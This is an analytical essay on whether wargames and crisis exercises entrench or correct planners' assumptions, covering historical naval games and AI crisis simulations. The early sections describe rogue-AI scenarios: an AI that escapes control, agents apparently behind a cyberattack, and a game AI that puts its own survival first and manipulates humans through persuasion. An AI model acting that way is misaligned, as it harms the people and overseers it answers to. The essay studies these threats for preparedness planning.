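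Participants also wanted a detailed response plan to exist before a crisis, but a plan written for one culprit could be disastrous against another. As an invented example, suppose that either China or a rogue AI is responsible, and that each response leads to the following losses, in arbitrary units.

| Response | Loss if China did it | Loss if a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 10 | 100 |
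| Cooperate closely with China | 60 | 10 |
| Take only defensive measures for now | 30 | 30 |

Write $p$ for the probability that China did it. The expected losses are

$$\text{mobilise: } 100 - 90p, \qquad \text{cooperate: } 10 + 50p, \qquad \text{defend: } 30.$$

Defensive measures are the best choice whenever $p$ is between 40% and about 78%. If officials think there is a 60% chance that China did it, they should neither mobilise nor cooperate yet, even though China is the most likely culprit. A playbook that names the adversary in its title would skip the defensive measures. Officials would go straight to the response they had rehearsed, cooperating with China if they had prepared only for a rogue AI, or mobilising if they had prepared only for China.

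The delay before anyone identifies the culprit is realistic, since OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face.

Smith and colleagues report that participants looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. "No-regret" is too generous a name for some of these, since participants themselves said that emergency measures would have large economic and social side effects, which they couldn't estimate. But shutting down a data centre unnecessarily is easier to undo than a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait.

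They also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing rogue AI. Of their requests, this may depend least on guessing the culprit correctly. The channel would be essential if an AI had escaped, and if China looked guilty, both governments could use it to find out whether they were about to fight over a mistake.

Sorting explanations by culprit may be too simple. On 8 April 2025, a think tank ran a crisis simulation in Washington in which several explanations could be true at once. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), it began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and then the possibility that China had developed AGI. If a foreign government stole a model and then lost control of it, neither a playbook for state attacks nor one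 for rogue AI would quite fit. Some participants played China and others played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, so at least the Chinese side could react.

One participant, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. RAND's participants had concluded that somebody should write one. Huang thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that covered all the possible threats, but he valued the workshop as a starting point for thinking about them. Both views can be right if the plan does not assume who the culprit is. It could specify who has authority to disconnect a power station and what evidence officials need before they blame anyone.

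### Changing China's goals but not its chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise based on its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by Adler, describes a session with about a dozen people. Adler played the AI, and other participants played roles that included the US president and a chief of staff. One man represented everyone working on AI safety.

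Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Dice decided the AI's values. Adler's character was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to. Fixing the pace and leaving the AI's intentions partly to chance is sensible if the designers are more confident about the pace than about the values. Players can then explore what happens when a fast-moving AI has good or bad intentions, but not what happens when progress takes 15 years.

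The game's assumptions about China are mostly about capability. The United States has far more computing power and more international influence, and play can begin as little as nine months before superintelligence. One player has published an account of two variants that change what a government wants. In "Plan A", the US government is more competent and more worried about AI than the player expects it to be in reality. It leads an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily even though it considers both a catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable.

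The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. In Plan A, the United States could threaten to go ahead and win the race, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In Optimal China, the Chinese government had nothing to offer a United States that was ahead and not very worried. It couldn't get economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. China could put all its effort into safety but couldn't make anyone else do the same.

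This suggests that China's lack of chips matters more than its goals in this exercise. Assuming a more reckless or more cautious Beijing would hardly change the result, though much of the debate about an AI race concerns that question. The result might be very different if the estimate of China's computing power were wrong.

The evidence is thin, though, because the account covers only one game of each variant. The AI's goals were drawn at random, so the humans may have been luckier in Plan A. The US government's attitude also differed between the two games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better China. People involved in the exercise thought the Chinese side could have pressed for a deal earlier and more aggressively. A fairer test would run the game several times, changing only China and keeping the American role and the AI's goals the same.

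The games also make assumptions about the AI's powers as an adversary. In the Optimal China game, AIs were so persuasive that everybody important needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between humans. The player doubted that real AIs would be that persuasive. A reader of the account objected that the world will contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because the instructions people give them matter as much as the underlying model. A participant replied that the game did include many AIs, but that the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. This disagreement affects what players learn to fear, because a single misaligned model threatens everybody if there are a few large groups, whereas millions of small groups might hold each other in check.

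A player who finds that a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027* unfolds much as the scenario predicts should not count this as a second, independent reason to believe the scenario. The scenario sets the pace of the exercise, and a member of the team that wrote it is the facilitator. *AI 2027* also says that it drew on wargames, along with trends, expert feedback and earlier forecasts. Its pace of progress may well have come from the trends, and only its political story from the wargames.

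### Who played, and what came of it

Staff of AI companies have played Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list four sessions for AI companies, two in 2021, one in 2022 and one in 2023, but do not name the companies. The other clients included universities, think tanks and insurers. At least 39 of the 43 games had some players who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

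Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places in RAND's four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The breakdown of participants has no category for AI company staff. This gap matters because participants thought the government might need AI companies' help to analyse a rogue model, and it seems that nobody was there to say how quickly a company could provide it. Company staff may have played other scenarios in the series, since RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the organisation has run hundreds of simulations for groups that include industry leaders.

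None of these published accounts documents a change to a company's or a government's plan. Smith and colleagues list five playbooks that participants wanted, but don't report that any agency has written one. They intend to ask future players to criticize draft playbooks, which would at least show how an exercise changes a draft. The Institute for Security and Technology said its results would inform the next phase of its own research. In March 2025, after six years of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would still like to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

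These games show how an assumption about China or a runaway AI gets into an exercise, but not whether it later becomes part of a standing plan. The best place to look for that might be the reports that Intelligence Rising's facilitators wrote for clients after about a quarter of the games. If any of the four AI company sessions led to such a report, it could show which of the game's assumptions the company accepted as findings.

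## The case that exercises harden assumptions about an adversary

Some of the bluntest criticism of wargames comes from people who run them. Weuve and colleagues call anything that stops a game from meeting its objectives a "wargame pathology", and they list how ten elements of a game, from the scenario to the audience, can fail. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, was more worried about games that seem to succeed. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) warns that a game can produce "valid-looking garbage", which its sponsors may be unable to tell from insight. A game that obviously fails does little harm to a plan because nobody cites it, so if exercises harden assumptions, the games that look successful are the greater concern.

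### Figures that outlive their reasons

A figure in a game database can stay in use after everyone has forgotten where it came from. Rubel gives an example in an appendix to the study by Weuve and colleagues. The college was using a computer simulation to work out the results of moves in a large student game, and the officers commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining about the outcomes. The staff eventually found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. Programmers had apparently entered that figure before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles arrived, and they had missed it when they updated other parts of the simulation. Rubel hated to think what decisions people might have based on it in the meantime.

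The players caught that error because they knew what their own aircraft could do. A wrong figure for Red's aircraft might have lasted longer, since no Red pilot would have been there to point it out.

An estimate of how well one's own weapons work can also contain an unstated assumption about the enemy. In *Wargames*, Haffa and Patton (2001) describe a US Air Force game about halting an armoured invasion with a small force of fighters flying from primitive bases. The concept depended on anti-armour munitions being very likely to destroy their targets. Earlier that year, RAND researchers had suggested that against a smart, adaptive enemy in difficult terrain, the munitions might destroy targets at only a fraction of the advertised rate. Because the assessors relied on computer runs from before the game, they used a high rate anyway, in effect assuming that the enemy would not adapt.

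Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Blue has to destroy 1,000 vehicles. If each munition has a 50% chance of destroying one, Blue needs about 2,000. At 10%, it needs about 10,000, and aircraft have to deliver them all to those primitive bases in time. According to Haffa and Patton, the game did not test whether the bases would have enough munitions if the munitions performed worse than expected, yet the concept "proved workable".

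Errors can also spread when designers reuse a model. Weuve and colleagues give the example of a simple air combat model built to supply inputs to a detailed logistics game. It may be good enough there but too crude for a game about air combat. The new users see the model's results but may not know what its designers left out. Intelligence Rising had a milder version of this problem when its outdated assumption about which companies led the AI race carried over from one session to the next.

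### A Red that behaves as Blue expects

According to Weuve and colleagues, Red players can make two opposite mistakes. They can "mirror-image", giving the adversary their own side's way of thinking, or they can stick rigidly to the adversary's accepted doctrine. Either way, Red rarely surprises Blue. For example, a player who follows Beijing's published policies to the letter will not surprise a Blue team that has read them.

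Blue may also avoid testing its assumptions about Red. Haffa and Patton describe a naval game in which Blue's commander, fearing mines and submarines, kept ships out of the shallow water on one side of a peninsula, even though they could have defended the peninsula best from there. There were no mines or submarines in that water. Blue won anyway, so the players had no reason to question their caution, and the navy learned nothing about whether its ships could survive in the shallows.

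The sponsor may also need a particular outcome. Rubel distinguishes games in which rules and tables determine every result from games in which umpires decide. Umpires who need a certain situation in the next round can choose battle results that lead to it. This is often sensible in a game meant for teaching, but such a game cannot show who would win a war.

A Naval War College game in 2000 illustrates the danger. It began on the brink of war, and Blue's commanders had to act fast to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick and aggressive decisions. This let Blue strike first and win an overwhelming victory. Afterwards, the game was judged to show that computer networks had made command faster and that this was a very good thing. Rubel, who was watching, thought the leadership had behaved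 too unrealistically for the game to support that judgement.

Rubel accepts that sponsors commonly hold games to get people to "buy into" a concept, but agreement among players can later be mistaken for evidence. He describes a large military organisation that combined the findings of many games by giving more weight to whatever came up most often. It mainly counted the comments of senior experts, and organisers tended to invite the same experts to one game after another. If one expert had said at five games that a rival would strike first, the organisation would have counted that single opinion as five findings.

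### What reaches the reader

The report on a game is the last chance to restore the caveats. Weuve and colleagues warn against "declaring victory", or writing that a game validated a concept. They think games raise issues rather than provide lessons. This is easier to forget when umpires don't record their interventions, such as letting a force do something that nobody has shown to be possible. An analyst who doesn't know about the ruling will attribute its consequences to the players' decisions.

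Time pressure adds to the problem. When a three-day game falls behind, its directors usually skip ahead, and the umpires fill in the decisions they assume the players would have made in between. Rubel wrote in his appendix that reports rarely, if ever, acknowledged such distortions. He doubted that senior readers would notice them. Some of those readers never get a full analysis because an impatient sponsor settles for the "quick look".

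Rubel accepts that games can teach something, but he calls the knowledge they produce "conditional". A game can suggest that one thing might cause another, and somebody then has to judge whether it would do so in reality. Some findings are firmer. In a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive, which was also true outside the game. Players who practise command and control also send real messages and give real orders, even if the battle is imaginary.

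These firmer findings are all about the players' own side. Someone had to imagine how Red would behave, so a game is least reliable about the adversary. A report that lists both kinds of finding together, in the same confident tone, encourages readers to trust them equally.

### The Japanese games before Midway

In early May 1942, senior Japanese naval officers met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse capturing Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, and destroying the aircraft carriers that would come to defend it. Admiral Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, hosted the game. His chief of staff, Ugaki, ran it and served as chief umpire.

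*Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016) applies the list of pathologies to these games. The planners assumed that the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor, would not leave until the attack on Midway began, and would then take three days to arrive. Yamamoto also doubted that the Americans would fight if they saw how strong he was. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, he dispersed his ships to avoid scaring the Americans off, which left his forces badly placed to support one another.

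The officer playing the Americans brought his carriers in much earlier than expected and attacked the Japanese carriers from the flank, damaging them badly. Hanson writes that an umpire declared the move "impossible" and removed the American carriers as a threat, despite the player's tearful pleas. In a separate attack, bombers from Midway scored nine hits on a roll of the dice, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* sank but returned in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji.

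When the real attack came on 4 June, the American carriers were already northeast of Midway, because the US Navy had decoded Japanese radio messages. Japan lost all four carriers it had sent. People usually conclude that the game predicted the disaster and an arrogant staff overruled it.

As far as the bombers are concerned, the moral is probably wrong. In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the curator Rob Doane points out that B-17 bombers from Midway did find the Japanese carriers in the real battle, dropped dozens of bombs and hit nothing. Bombers flying level at high altitude were very bad at hitting moving ships. Rubel also thinks the Japanese were right to correct a freak result. He compares it to a student game in which a weak Red fleet hammered a stronger Blue one by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The probability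 of that is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032,$$

or about three in ten thousand. If a game will be played only once, an umpire who knows how a weapon usually performs has good reason to overrule the dice.

The testimony is also weak. No records of the game survive, and the story about Ugaki and the bombers comes from a 1951 book by Mitsuo Fuchida, an airman who attended. Historians have caught Fuchida in several errors, including a false claim that he was present at the Japanese surrender. The Naval War College Museum knows of no other account that corroborates the story. Hanson notes that Fuchida's co-author, Okumiya, was the umpire whom Ugaki overruled, which makes him a second witness but hardly an impartial one.

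The ruling against the American carriers is harder to defend, because it had nothing to do with the accuracy of bombers. Here Hanson draws on a separate critique by another Japanese writer, Masataka Chihaya. The umpire had no evidence that the carriers could not be near Midway. Their presence there was "impossible" because the plan assumed they would be at Pearl Harbor, so he relied on that assumption to reject a test of it.

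Yamamoto asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while its aircraft were away attacking Midway. An air officer replied with a motto that roughly means "We'll wipe them out!" Rubel says the question seems to have been ignored, whereas Hanson reports that Yamamoto told the carrier commander, Nagumo, to hold back half his level bombers, armed with torpedoes. That order was only spoken, and Nagumo's force did not follow it. Both accounts agree that the plan did not change, so the assumption stayed in it.

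Midway meets most of the four-part test for lock-in. The plan depended on the American carriers being late, and contrary evidence reached the planners before they sailed. On 7 and 8 May, in the Battle of the Coral Sea, American aircraft sank one Japanese carrier and left two others unable to take part in the Midway operation. The admiral who had commanded there reported to a second round of gaming on 25 May. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway 27 May 1942* (2009) adds that this final round exposed a gap in the planned air search. This evidence gave the planners reason to doubt that the American carriers would wait at Pearl Harbor, though it did not show where they would be in June.

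The planners could have revised the plan without cancelling the operation. Rubel thinks the game should at least have led to more searches in the area from which an ambush could come. Suppose an ambush would have set the operation back 100 times as much as the extra searches, and the searches would reliably have prevented one. The searches would then have been worthwhile if the chance of an ambush was above 1%.

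There is no good evidence that the game supplied the assumption or made anyone believe it more. Yamamoto's staff had written it into the plan before the game began, and after months of victories many senior commanders thought Americans lacked fighting spirit. Several participants had doubts but kept them private. Nagumo said he would rather go to Midway and die than "be branded a coward". The game may have hardened the plan without changing what anyone believed. It was the last step before the emperor's approval, which came on 5 May, and an objection that nobody had raised in four days of gaming would have been very hard to raise afterwards.

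### Team B and the Soviet threat

At Midway, the umpires protected the assumption that Red had challenged. A red team can also introduce a doubtful assumption itself, as happened in the Team B exercise of 1976. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed panels of outside experts, known as Team B, to write their own assessments of Soviet strategic power, using the same intelligence as the government's analysts, who were Team A. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives. Team B was the kind of red team that criticises its own side, and the exercise did not involve a game.

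Pipes's panel accused the American analysts behind the official estimates of mirror-imaging. It said they believed that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring a war and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. The panel thought the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. This assumption about intent affected how the panel read evidence about capability. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It also reasoned in a way that kept a lack of evidence from counting against the assumption. It found no proof that the Soviet navy had a working way to detect American submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one that American intelligence had missed.

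Team B's conclusions leaked to the press before the end of 1976. Pipes and another panel member, Paul Nitze, belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending and against the SALT II arms treaty. Ronald Reagan joined the committee, and after he became president in 1981 he brought Pipes onto the National Security Council staff and made Nitze an arms negotiator. Team B's view of the Soviet Union then had advocates inside the government, although they would probably have argued for it even without the exercise.

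Later evidence suggests that the panel overestimated Soviet capabilities. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, put the number of Backfire bombers in 1984 at 235, less than half the panel's forecast. When the CIA reviewed its own record in 1989, it found that official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also repeatedly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Some of these estimates predate Team B, so the exercise can't have caused the whole error.

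Pipes kept defending the panel's account of Soviet intentions, which is harder to refute. Soviet officers did write about how to win a nuclear war. But armed forces are supposed to plan for wars their governments hope to avoid, so those writings do not show that Soviet leaders thought they could win one.

Team B is a weaker case of lock-in than Midway. It is hard to name a standing plan that depended on its report, because the American military build-up had other causes, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Policymakers also received contrary evidence in 1983, when the CIA told Congress that Soviet military spending had grown much more slowly since 1976 than the agency had thought. The build-up continued, but its supporters could reasonably argue that the Soviet arsenal was still enormous.

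The panel also held its beliefs before the exercise began. Its own report stated that its members had been chosen because they took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus. Readers who knew this would have learned little from the panel's gloomy conclusions, which would have seemed far more persuasive to anyone who heard only that independent experts had examined the secret evidence and found the threat worse than the CIA admitted.

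### Beliefs that came before the exercise

Both cases therefore support the main reply to the hardening view, which is that planners bring their beliefs to the exercise and would have acted on them anyway. The Japanese navy also gamed the attack on Pearl Harbor, in September 1941. In that game, Red's patrols disrupted the attack and sank two Japanese carriers, so the planners changed the fleet's route to reduce the chance of detection. Yamamoto was in charge both times, and Hanson attributes the difference to the navy's culture, which was still wary of the United States in 1941 and overconfident by the following May. If gaming a plan were enough to harden its assumptions, the planners' assumptions should have hardened before Pearl Harbor too.

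The reply refutes the claim that exercises gave Yamamoto's staff or Pipes's panel their view of the enemy, but an exercise may still have made people surer of a view they already held. The reply also barely applies to readers who weren't there and had no firm view until they saw the result.

The reply is weakest for figures stored in databases and models. Nobody at the Naval War College believed that aircraft were only 25% effective at night. The figure survived because it was in the code, and it affected games whose players would have rejected it if they had known. An AI company could have the same problem if its staff reused a scenario containing an old estimate of how many months a rival needs to catch up. No public evidence shows that this has happened. Executives who are wrong about a rival at least know what they believe and can argue about it, but they may never discuss a number in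 a reused scenario.

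## The case that exercises expose wrong assumptions

Staff at the US Naval War College found the outdated figure for night flying because players kept complaining about the results. People who think exercises expose wrong assumptions would say that games are meant to catch such errors. A planner working alone can leave a weak premise in a plan for years because nobody gains by attacking it, but an opponent in a game can win by finding it.

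*Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) contrasts games with the computer simulations of whole campaigns that the Pentagon uses to choose weapons. In a simulation, analysts build the commanders' decisions into the program and its inputs, so neither side can do anything the analysts didn't think of. Leaving people out can be misleading. Hanley cites research finding that 80–90% of the pilots shot down in Korea and Vietnam did not see their attackers until it was too late to react. An analyst who compared only the two sides' radars and missiles would miss the main reason those pilots lost.

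Suppose an AI company's plan assumes that anyone who steals its model will break in over the network. A reviewer who shares that assumption will suggest better network defences. A player in an exercise, told to get the model by any means, might bribe an engineer instead. If this works once, the player may have been lucky or the control staff may have ruled leniently. If it works in six games out of eight, with different players and whether or not the attacking team has good hackers, the company should worry more about its trust in its staff than about its estimate of the hackers.

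### The through ticket to Manila

Between the world wars, officers at the Naval War College simulated war with Japan in many games. The American plan for such a war was called War Plan Orange, after the colour planners had assigned to Japan. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017), a history based on all the surviving games from the college's senior course, traces how that plan changed.

Until the mid-1930s, the US Navy intended to send its fleet straight from Hawaii to the Philippines, an American possession it expected Japan to invade at the start of the war. This plan was called the "through ticket to Manila". From the Philippines, the fleet would destroy Japan's battleships in one battle and then blockade Japan until it came to terms. The route passed through the Mandates, islands that Japan had gained in the First World War and could use as bases for aircraft and submarines.

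Each year the college held a month-long "big game", which usually simulated all or part of the plan. In the 1933 game, the Japanese side attacked the American fleet as it steamed west. The American fleet was still the stronger one after the battle, and the game would have looked like a success if the analysis had stopped there. But torpedoes had damaged most of the American battleships, and Captain Wilbur van Auken, who headed the college's research department, considered what would happen to them next. They were afloat only because their crews kept pumping out water, and the harbour in the southern Philippines had no dry dock, so they would settle on the bottom as soon as the pumping stopped. The damaged Japanese battleships could go home to fully equipped shipyards.

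Naval officers assumed that the strength of a battle fleet was proportional to the square of its number of ships. The United States had 15 battleships and Japan had nine, so the ratio of their strengths was

$$15^2 : 9^2 = 225 : 81,$$

or nearly three to one. Suppose that eight American battleships are out of action and Japan has repaired all nine of its own. The ratio becomes

$$7^2 : 9^2 = 49 : 81,$$

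and Japan has the stronger fleet, although it hasn't sunk a single American battleship.

The college's president sent van Auken's analysis to the chief of naval operations, the navy's most senior officer. The navy then changed to a step-by-step advance, in which it would capture islands and set up repair bases along the way. In 1935 General Douglas MacArthur, the army's chief of staff, signed a joint plan that no longer provided for relieving the Philippines. The Marines made assaults on defended islands their main role in future wars, and from 1935 every big war game included the capture of island bases.

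Planners could have worked this out at a desk. A treaty signed in 1922 barred the United States from fortifying the Philippines further, and Manila's only floating dry dock had been built for the battleships of 1907, which were about half the size of later ones. But the navy's exercises at sea concentrated on the battle at the end of the voyage. In the game, officers had to fight their way there and then account for the damage.

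### How much credit the game deserves

Several people had seen the problem before 1933. Chester Nimitz, who later commanded the Pacific Fleet, explained as a student that the fleet would have to seize bases on its way west. *Moulding War's Thinking*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, quotes the passage, and the U.S. Naval Institute dates his college thesis to 1923. Van Auken himself wrote in 1931 that the navy had neither the ships nor the repair bases for a war against Japan. Friedman said in *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a recorded Hoover Institution discussion, that an army officer had responded to the 1933 game by saying the navy had been kidding itself for years about reaching Manila in time.

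Friedman argues that the game gave these objections enough weight to change the plan. Giving up the relief of the Philippines meant abandoning an American garrison, which the army could not easily accept. A doubt in a student's paper would hardly have been enough, but the game let the planners describe in detail what happened when the fleet tried to get through.

The evidence for this is good but circumstantial. Van Auken's analysis is the only game material that, according to the War Plans Division's files, reached the chief of naval operations, and the plan changed within two years. However, the correspondence between the college and the planners has not survived, so nobody can trace how the decision was made. In the book, Friedman writes that it is "difficult to avoid associating" the changes with the game. A short 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution states that the comments on the game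 "caused" the revision, which is a stronger claim than the order of events supports.

Treaties, intelligence and budgets explain less of the change than one might expect. The treaty created the problem, but planners kept the through ticket for a decade after it took effect. American codebreakers had learned about Japan's naval exercises from its radio signals, but apparently nobody told the college, which had to infer Japan's strategy from its geography and fleet size. Officers in Washington may still have used the intercepts when they revised the plan. Money mattered more later, when the war in Europe, and especially the fall of France in 1940, led to the huge building programme behind the wartime fleet.

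Other games made the 1933 result more credible. For three years running, the college's big game simulated a war with Britain in which the American fleet tried to set up a base off West Africa. Players found this very difficult without a chain of bases along the way. The same weakness appeared against a different enemy in a different ocean, so it did not depend on a particular view of the Japanese.

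Repeated play also changed the design of aircraft carriers. When the games began, the college assumed that a carrier with a damaged flight deck would need a shipyard and miss the rest of the campaign. Flight decks were damaged so often in the games that the navy looked for decks a crew could repair quickly. Friedman believes that without such decks the United States would have had no usable carriers in the Pacific at vital times in 1942 and 1943.

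### What the players did not find out

Two decades of games failed to correct some serious mistakes. The navy thought it understood night fighting, but it generally did not exercise at night for fear of fatal accidents, so it lacked the experience to correct the game's rules. The Japanese did practise at night, and they won the Battle of Savo Island in August 1942. The college's staff had never heard of the Japanese Type 93 torpedo, so they can't be faulted for leaving it out of the games. It could travel about 20 kilometres, roughly as far as a cruiser could shoot. American officers did not realise this until 1943 and blamed submarines for some of the hits.

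The games that exposed the weakness of the through ticket also hardened a doubtful assumption about cruisers. The college proposed leaving torpedoes off American cruisers, based on the major fleet battles it had gamed. In 1935 Rear Admiral Thomas Hart objected that every other navy armed its cruisers with them. By then, the games had also shown that cruisers might often meet the enemy alone or in small groups before any major battle, when torpedoes could be valuable.

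Some errors were in the tables that both sides used, so even a clever opponent could not correct them. From 1926 the rules gave foreign aircraft the same performance as their American equivalents, which is a form of mirror-imaging. Friedman also said in the Hoover Institution discussion that Admiral William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, "cheats" by crediting British guns with hitting much harder than they did, to show that the 1922 treaty was a bad deal.

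American planners' longest-held assumption was that a blockaded Japan would accept reasonable terms. The games left out the politics of ending a war, so no player got the chance to refuse them. Many Japanese said after the war that they had known it was lost when the Americans took Saipan in June 1944, yet Japan fought on for more than a year.

No surviving game includes the attack on Pearl Harbor either. The officers playing Japan were free to choose their moves, but the college had taught them all to weigh likely gains against likely losses. Under its rules, an alert defence could have inflicted very heavy losses on the attackers.

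### Nimitz's claim

The most quoted evidence for wargames is a remark Admiral Nimitz made long after the war. In *An Address to Naval War College* (Nimitz, 1960), he described the value of his training there, saying that so many people had re-enacted the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The familiar version of the quotation makes an exception for the kamikaze attacks. Writers often misdate the speech to 1950. People still use it to argue for wargaming, as in an article in the US Army War College's War Room (2026).

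Taken literally, the claim is hard to square with Pearl Harbor, the long-range torpedoes or the night battles. It is more plausible as a claim about how much ground the games covered. Suppose that a certain kind of battle has a 2% chance of coming up in any one game, and that the college plays 200 games (both figures are invented). The probability that at least one group of players meets it is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98.$$

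Somebody will almost certainly have played that battle, and after the war the game will look like foresight. But a planner who read all 200 reports beforehand would have found many different wars and little to show which one was coming. Friedman makes a similar point less critically when he compares the games to an encyclopedia of possible kinds of warfare in the Pacific.

A 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution calls the quotation part of a "myth". It says that traditional naval officers often dismissed the games, and it attributes the games' influence mainly to the generation of officers who learned from them. John Lillard's *Playing War* also plays down the games' originality, describing them as a shared experience that changed the navy because they were so persistent, widespread and flexible. Nimitz himself made a more modest claim in a speech at the college five days before Pearl Harbor.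 According to Jon Scott Logel, a professor there who wrote another of the Hoover essays, Nimitz praised the college for strengthening its graduates' reasoning. That is easier to believe than the claim that they foresaw the war, and better reasoning would have helped them replace a wrong assumption after the fighting began.

### Marines without air support

Players report that games correct their assumptions. Lambert and Quinn (2020), in *Wargaming Lessons from Exercise Sea Dragon*, describe an annual knock-out tournament at the US Marine Corps University in which teams fight each other in a simulation. Lambert's team expected to control the air, based on its members' experience of real operations. It also assumed it would stay in contact with its units and outnumber the enemy.

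None of this held up against a Russian force with modern air defences. In every match, the team's attack helicopters lost more than half their capability. In 80% of one team's matches, the enemy destroyed the brigade or regimental headquarters at the start. Lambert's team learned to rely on ground-based weapons, move its most valuable equipment more often, and give orders that units could follow without a headquarters.

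This is good evidence that the players changed their minds, partly because Lambert and Quinn make the unflattering admission that teams usually blamed the simulation first. It is weaker evidence that the new beliefs are correct. Lambert led the winning team two years in a row, which gives him a reason to think well of the tournament. The article gives percentages without the number of matches, and the percentages are consistent with as few as five. The helicopters' losses also depended on how the software rated Russian air defences, and more matches with the same software would not reveal a mistake in that rating.

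Lambert and Quinn advise players to accept the results as reality and adapt. This trains officers well, but a Naval War College student who followed the advice would never have complained about the figure for night flying.

Another player, LaVopa, credits the Naval War College's Halsey Alfa games in *Building Warfighting Competence* with challenging his assumptions about American capabilities. Like the Marines' trust in their headquarters, these were beliefs about the player's own side, which fits Rubel's view that games are least reliable about the adversary. A player's report of changed beliefs is also weak evidence that a plan was revised. Lambert and Quinn describe changes in how they played, which don't establish that any real headquarters became harder to destroy.

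### Why the 1933 game could change a plan

One advantage of the 1933 game over many exercises was that it let the Japanese side ruin the American plan. In a game before Midway, by contrast, an umpire removed the American carriers that threatened the Japanese plan. According to *Moulding War's Thinking*, American military games before the 2003 invasion of Iraq also kept play within the invasion plan and limited what Iraqi paramilitary forces could do. Those forces were later crucial to the insurgency.

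The college also ran wargames often and kept changing the adversary. *Moulding War's Thinking* draws on research by the wargaming historian Matthew Caffrey, who found that the faculty gave Japan different strengths and weaknesses in each game. Students who asked earlier graduates for tips got contradictory answers, so they had to learn what the enemy could do by playing. This made it hard for any one picture of Japan to become common knowledge. Intelligence Rising lacked this protection because its core rules stayed nearly constant.

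The navy's War Plans Division accepted only graduates of the Naval War College, so the people who wrote the war plans had played the games themselves. Until 1934 the college belonged to the office of the chief of naval operations, and for most of 1930–34 the chief was Admiral William Pratt, a former president of the college. The college's influence declined after the navy moved it into its school system, although the games had not suddenly become worse. There is no sign that anyone consulted the college in 1938 about a proposed new type of large cruiser. Before the Iraq war, the State Department ran a wide-ranging strategic game, but senior leaders ignored the results.

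Finally, the navy had time to act on what it learned. The joint plan of 1935 came about two years after the 1933 game, and the United States did not enter the war for another six years. After the plan changed, ships and landing craft still had to be built and Marines trained. An AI company can rewrite a playbook much faster than a navy can build a fleet, but it also has less time. If it took two years to act on the lessons of a game about a rival developer, the rival could have released several new models by then.

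## The case that organisations fix their plans whatever the exercises show

Before the Iraq war, senior leaders ignored the State Department's game. People who think organisations settle their plans whatever the exercises show would call that the normal result and the 1933 naval game a rare exception. They argue that by the time anyone games a plan, it has usually become hard to change. Suppliers have contracts, staff have trained on the procedures, someone's promotion depends on the plan's success, and a leader may have promised it in public. On this view, exercises neither cause lock-in nor cure it, and a company that wants better plans would waste its effort improving its exercises.

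### Routines and escalating commitment

Part of this argument comes from political science. *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1986) examined how military routines can contribute to the outbreak of war. A routine is a procedure that an organisation works out in advance so that many people can act together without fresh instructions. An army needs one to move a million men by rail, but in a crisis its leaders may be able to choose only from what the staff has prepared.

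The usual example is Germany in 1914. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that France might stay out of the war and told his chief of staff, Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a deployment. The staff had kept a separate plan for the east but stopped updating it in 1913. General von Staab, a railway specialist, later argued in a book that the trains could have managed the change. If he was right, Moltke's belief that the plan was rigid constrained Germany more than the railways did.

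Routines raise the cost of revising a plan, so it can be reasonable to keep one that rests on a doubtful assumption. If contracts and training raised that cost from 2 units to 12 in the earlier example, the threshold for revising the plan would rise from 10% to 60%. Planners who put the probability at 17% should then keep the plan, even if an exercise raises their estimate to 40%.

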